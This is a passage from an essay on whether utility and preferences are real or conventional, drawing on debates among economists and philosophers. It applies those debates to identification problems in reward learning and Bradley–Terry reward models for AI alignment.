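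Other evidence can also help with prediction when few choices have been observed. Beck discusses another of Guala's examples, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would give if his neighbours did. A behaviourist can also use the regret as a clue to what Tony will choose, so accepting reports of regret as evidence doesn't settle what a preference is. Beck objects that a behaviourist has no simple account of why regret should be a clue, whereas a mentalist can say that it comes from the same wish that would make Tony give.

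An economist can still define economics as the study of choices alone. Dietrich and List consider this coherent, if arbitrary. They also point out that what counts as observable changes over time, as it did when microscopes improved.

### When a convention becomes a claim

The dispute affects when economists can call a normalisation harmless. Behaviourists can do so if it doesn't change any choice the theory predicts, but mentalists have to allow that it may still misdescribe someone's state of mind. For an applied economist, whether a normalisation is harmless depends on what the estimates are for.

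In one of Lewbel's examples, a person buys a bicycle whenever their utility from buying it, compared with not buying, is above zero. Cubing this number turns 2 into 8 and −2 into −8, so it doesn't change any purchase. Lewbel writes that without more information we could never tell which version was the person's actual utility level, which suggests that there is a fact we can't learn. Dietrich and List, however, report that most economists would see no fact about which of several equivalent utility functions is the right one, and wouldn't find it meaningful to say that someone's utility is twice as high in one situation as in another. The same kind of mathematical result is compatible with both the view that we can't know which function is right and the view that there is no such fact to know.

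An economist can still consistently treat some cases as conceptual and others as identification limits. The test is whether two functions that fit the data would predict different choices in another situation the theory covers. Two ordinal utility functions with the same ranking never do, so the difference between them is conceptual. In the example of actions L and R, the true and shaped rewards fit the same behaviour but predict opposite choices if R starts to lead to state 1. The missing payoff is therefore an identification limit, even for a strict behaviourist.

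By the same test, anchor actions are substantive claims, and so is setting the value of owning no car to zero in every year of someone's life. Other cases are harder:

| What the data leave open | Choices that would differ | For a behaviourist | For a mentalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spacing of an ordinal utility | None among sure options | A convention | A convention, unless it is meant to measure strength of preference |
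| A missing payoff in a dynamic model | Choices after an action's results change | Unknown | Unknown |
| How much a farmer likes rain | Choices that affect how much rain the farmer gets | Depends on whether the theory covers such choices | Unknown |
| The scale of Rosa's utility relative to Tom's | None that either makes alone | A convention | Possibly unknown |

The farmer example shows that whether a preference matters depends on which situations a theory covers. A liking for rain makes no difference in a theory of umbrella purchases, but in a theory that also covers holidays, it could affect a choice between rainy Bergen and dry Seville.

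Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about whether there is any fact about how Rosa's and Tom's utilities compare. Neither person's choices depend on the comparison, so for a strict behaviourist there is no such fact. Dietrich and List quote the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that we judge other people's utility from their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction as well as their choices. If Rosa trembles at the thought of a museum and Tom yawns at the thought of a lake, a mentalist can count that as evidence that more is at stake for Rosa.

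### What economists themselves believe

No survey seems to have asked economists whether they think utility is real. The philosophers in this debate rely on published work and their own impressions, and their accounts differ in emphasis. Beck writes that many economists endorse behaviourism. Guala thinks most economists don't care much about behaviourism, and that today's supporters of revealed preference mainly want to keep psychology out of economics.

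The closest surveys were about other topics. *What's Worth Knowing* (2025) reports the views of about 8,000 academic economists on which topics and objectives their field should pursue. In *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, Beebe and Dellsén surveyed 1,798 researchers in seven sciences, including economics, and in the history and philosophy of science. They asked about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world correctly, including what nobody can observe. Natural scientists tended to be more realist than social scientists, and social scientists in mainly quantitative fields tended to be more realist than other social scientists. A follow-up by Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026), *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, covered 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists, but no economists.

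Even if an economist gave strongly realist answers to these surveys, we couldn't infer their view of utility. They could believe that inflation is as real as rainfall and still regard a utility function as a convenient summary.

### Where a true reward exists

In a simulation, a true reward exists because someone specified it. If two rewards fit the demonstrations, the experimenter can check which is correct. For example, when Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 20 portals, they could compare the learned reward with the one that defined the task.

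The file can also contain details that don't affect the household robot's incentives. Suppose it assigns a reward of 100 to each step in the kitchen and 0 to each step in the hall. The file specifies 100, but the robot would have the same incentives if it specified 1. So even when a true reward function exists, some of its features may be conventions.

A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a score for the human rater, and estimates the scores. Nobody can look up the rater's actual scores in a file. A behaviourist would take the estimated scores to be a summary of the rater's answers, while a mentalist would take them to be estimates of how the rater evaluates the responses, but both would fit the same network to the same labels.

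In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some human values may be incommensurable, in which case a person has no complete ranking for a utility function to represent. They also argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people's values mean to them. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people concerned negotiate those standards.

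A developer can partly test whether a rater has a complete ranking. Suppose a rater compares a warm letter of condolence with a frank one and picks each half the time. The developer then fixes an awkward phrase in the warm letter, and the rater prefers the corrected version to the original 90 percent of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the even split means the warm and frank letters have equal scores, so the corrected letter should also beat the frank one 90 percent of the time. If the rater still picks it only about half the time, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three comparisons, and the rater may have no settled view about how warmth compares with frankness.

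Another possible explanation is that people are less reliable when they compare very different letters. A model with a complete ranking and more noise for such pairs could fit the same answers. Supporters of reward learning can also point out that somebody has to judge whether an assistant meets the standards for its role. If developers train on those judgements, they will face many of the same identification problems, though they may have a better idea of what they are trying to measure.

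Economists have had a similar argument about welfare. Many behavioural economists respond to inconsistent choices by assuming that people have true preferences concealed by psychological errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this picture of a rational agent inside each person as psychologically and philosophically problematic. Bernheim avoids this picture by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's split between a reward and a planner also separates what someone wants from their errors. If a rater always favours whichever answer appears on the left, correcting for position might uncover a preference or leave only random choices.

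Some reward models learn from the judgements of other AI systems. Guala's account can apply to these AI judges without any claim about what they experience, because a disposition to choose one answer over another can have many causes. Attributing such a disposition to a judge is enough to predict its labels. But the disposition doesn't show that anyone benefits when a chatbot gives the answers the judge favours, just as the choices of Schipper's box don't show that the box has any welfare.

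### Why identification doesn't settle whether there is a fact

Suppose two rewards fit every label a rater could give to pairs of answers. To conclude that the difference between them means nothing, one must also assume that anything real about what the rater values would show up in those labels. That assumption is a view about the rater, and no identification theorem contains it.

The premise is often false for one kind of label. For example, a rater's labels might only rank right answers, "I don't know" and wrong answers. Those labels don't show how sure a chatbot should be before it answers a question about a drug dose. The developer can ask the rater whether the chatbot should answer when it is 80 percent sure. If the rater firmly says no, on different days and however the question is worded, the original labels missed something the developer could have learned.

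If the rater's yes or no instead depends on the wording, there may be no threshold to discover. A developer who sets one is then making a decision, and calling it an estimate of what the rater wants would be misleading. Unstable answers don't prove that there is no threshold, because a tired rater with firm views can also give them.

Either way, the developer has to give the rewards some spacing, because the system's behaviour can depend on it. But the fact that the system needs a number doesn't show that the rater has one in mind.

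Even if only one ranking fits all of a person's choices, that doesn't prove the person has those preferences. Imagine a diner who can't decide and always orders whatever comes first in the alphabet. He picks dumplings over noodles and noodles over soup. If an economist offers him every possible menu, exactly one ranking of the dishes will fit all his choices. Yet he may not care what he eats. If the restaurant renames the dumplings "steamed dumplings", they will drop to the bottom of his ranking.

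A behaviourist can reply that the customer has a preference over the names of dishes. This is a fair description of the pattern and predicts what he will order after the change, but it gives the restaurant no reason to think he enjoys dumplings.

Sometimes the procedure produces a unique answer even though no reward fits the comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the fit, but any other scores fit worse. The equal scores predict a 50 percent win rate in every pair instead of the actual 60 percent.

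### What someone prefers and what they think is right

Raters can also report either which reply they enjoy more or which one they think the chatbot should have given. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about a colleague's stammer, and one reply is funny and cruel while the other is kind but dull. A rater might enjoy the cruel reply more and still think the chatbot should have given the kind one. The rater would then give opposite labels when asked "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should it have said?" If a developer mixes answers to the two questions, a reward model will fit one score to both enjoyment and judgments about what the chatbot should say.

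Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a rater's answer to "Which should it have said?" is fallible evidence about what is right. Raters in a society that took slavery for granted might have agreed about it almost perfectly. A reward model could have predicted their judgements without error, but even unlimited labels would have identified only what those raters believed.

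Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. They can still accept that raters have moral attitudes, that a reward model can misrepresent those attitudes, and that some attitudes rest on false information or contradict each other. They can also agree with realists that fitting the labels perfectly doesn't justify the raters' views. Neither side has to dispute any of the identification theorems, which relate a function to the data it would produce.

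Realists and anti-realists may disagree about whether anything remains unknown after the best possible inquiry. Suppose two reward functions agree with every judgement that well-informed raters would make after long reflection, but differ about how much worse it is to break a promise than to tell a lie. A realist can say that one of the functions may be correct and that we don't know which. An anti-realist who thinks that morality consists of what such raters would conclude has to say that there is nothing further to know.

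A view about what preferences are doesn't settle whether there are moral truths. A behaviourist, who thinks "prefers" only summarises choices, can still believe that cruelty is wrong whatever people choose, and someone who thinks preferences are real mental states can deny that there are any moral truths.
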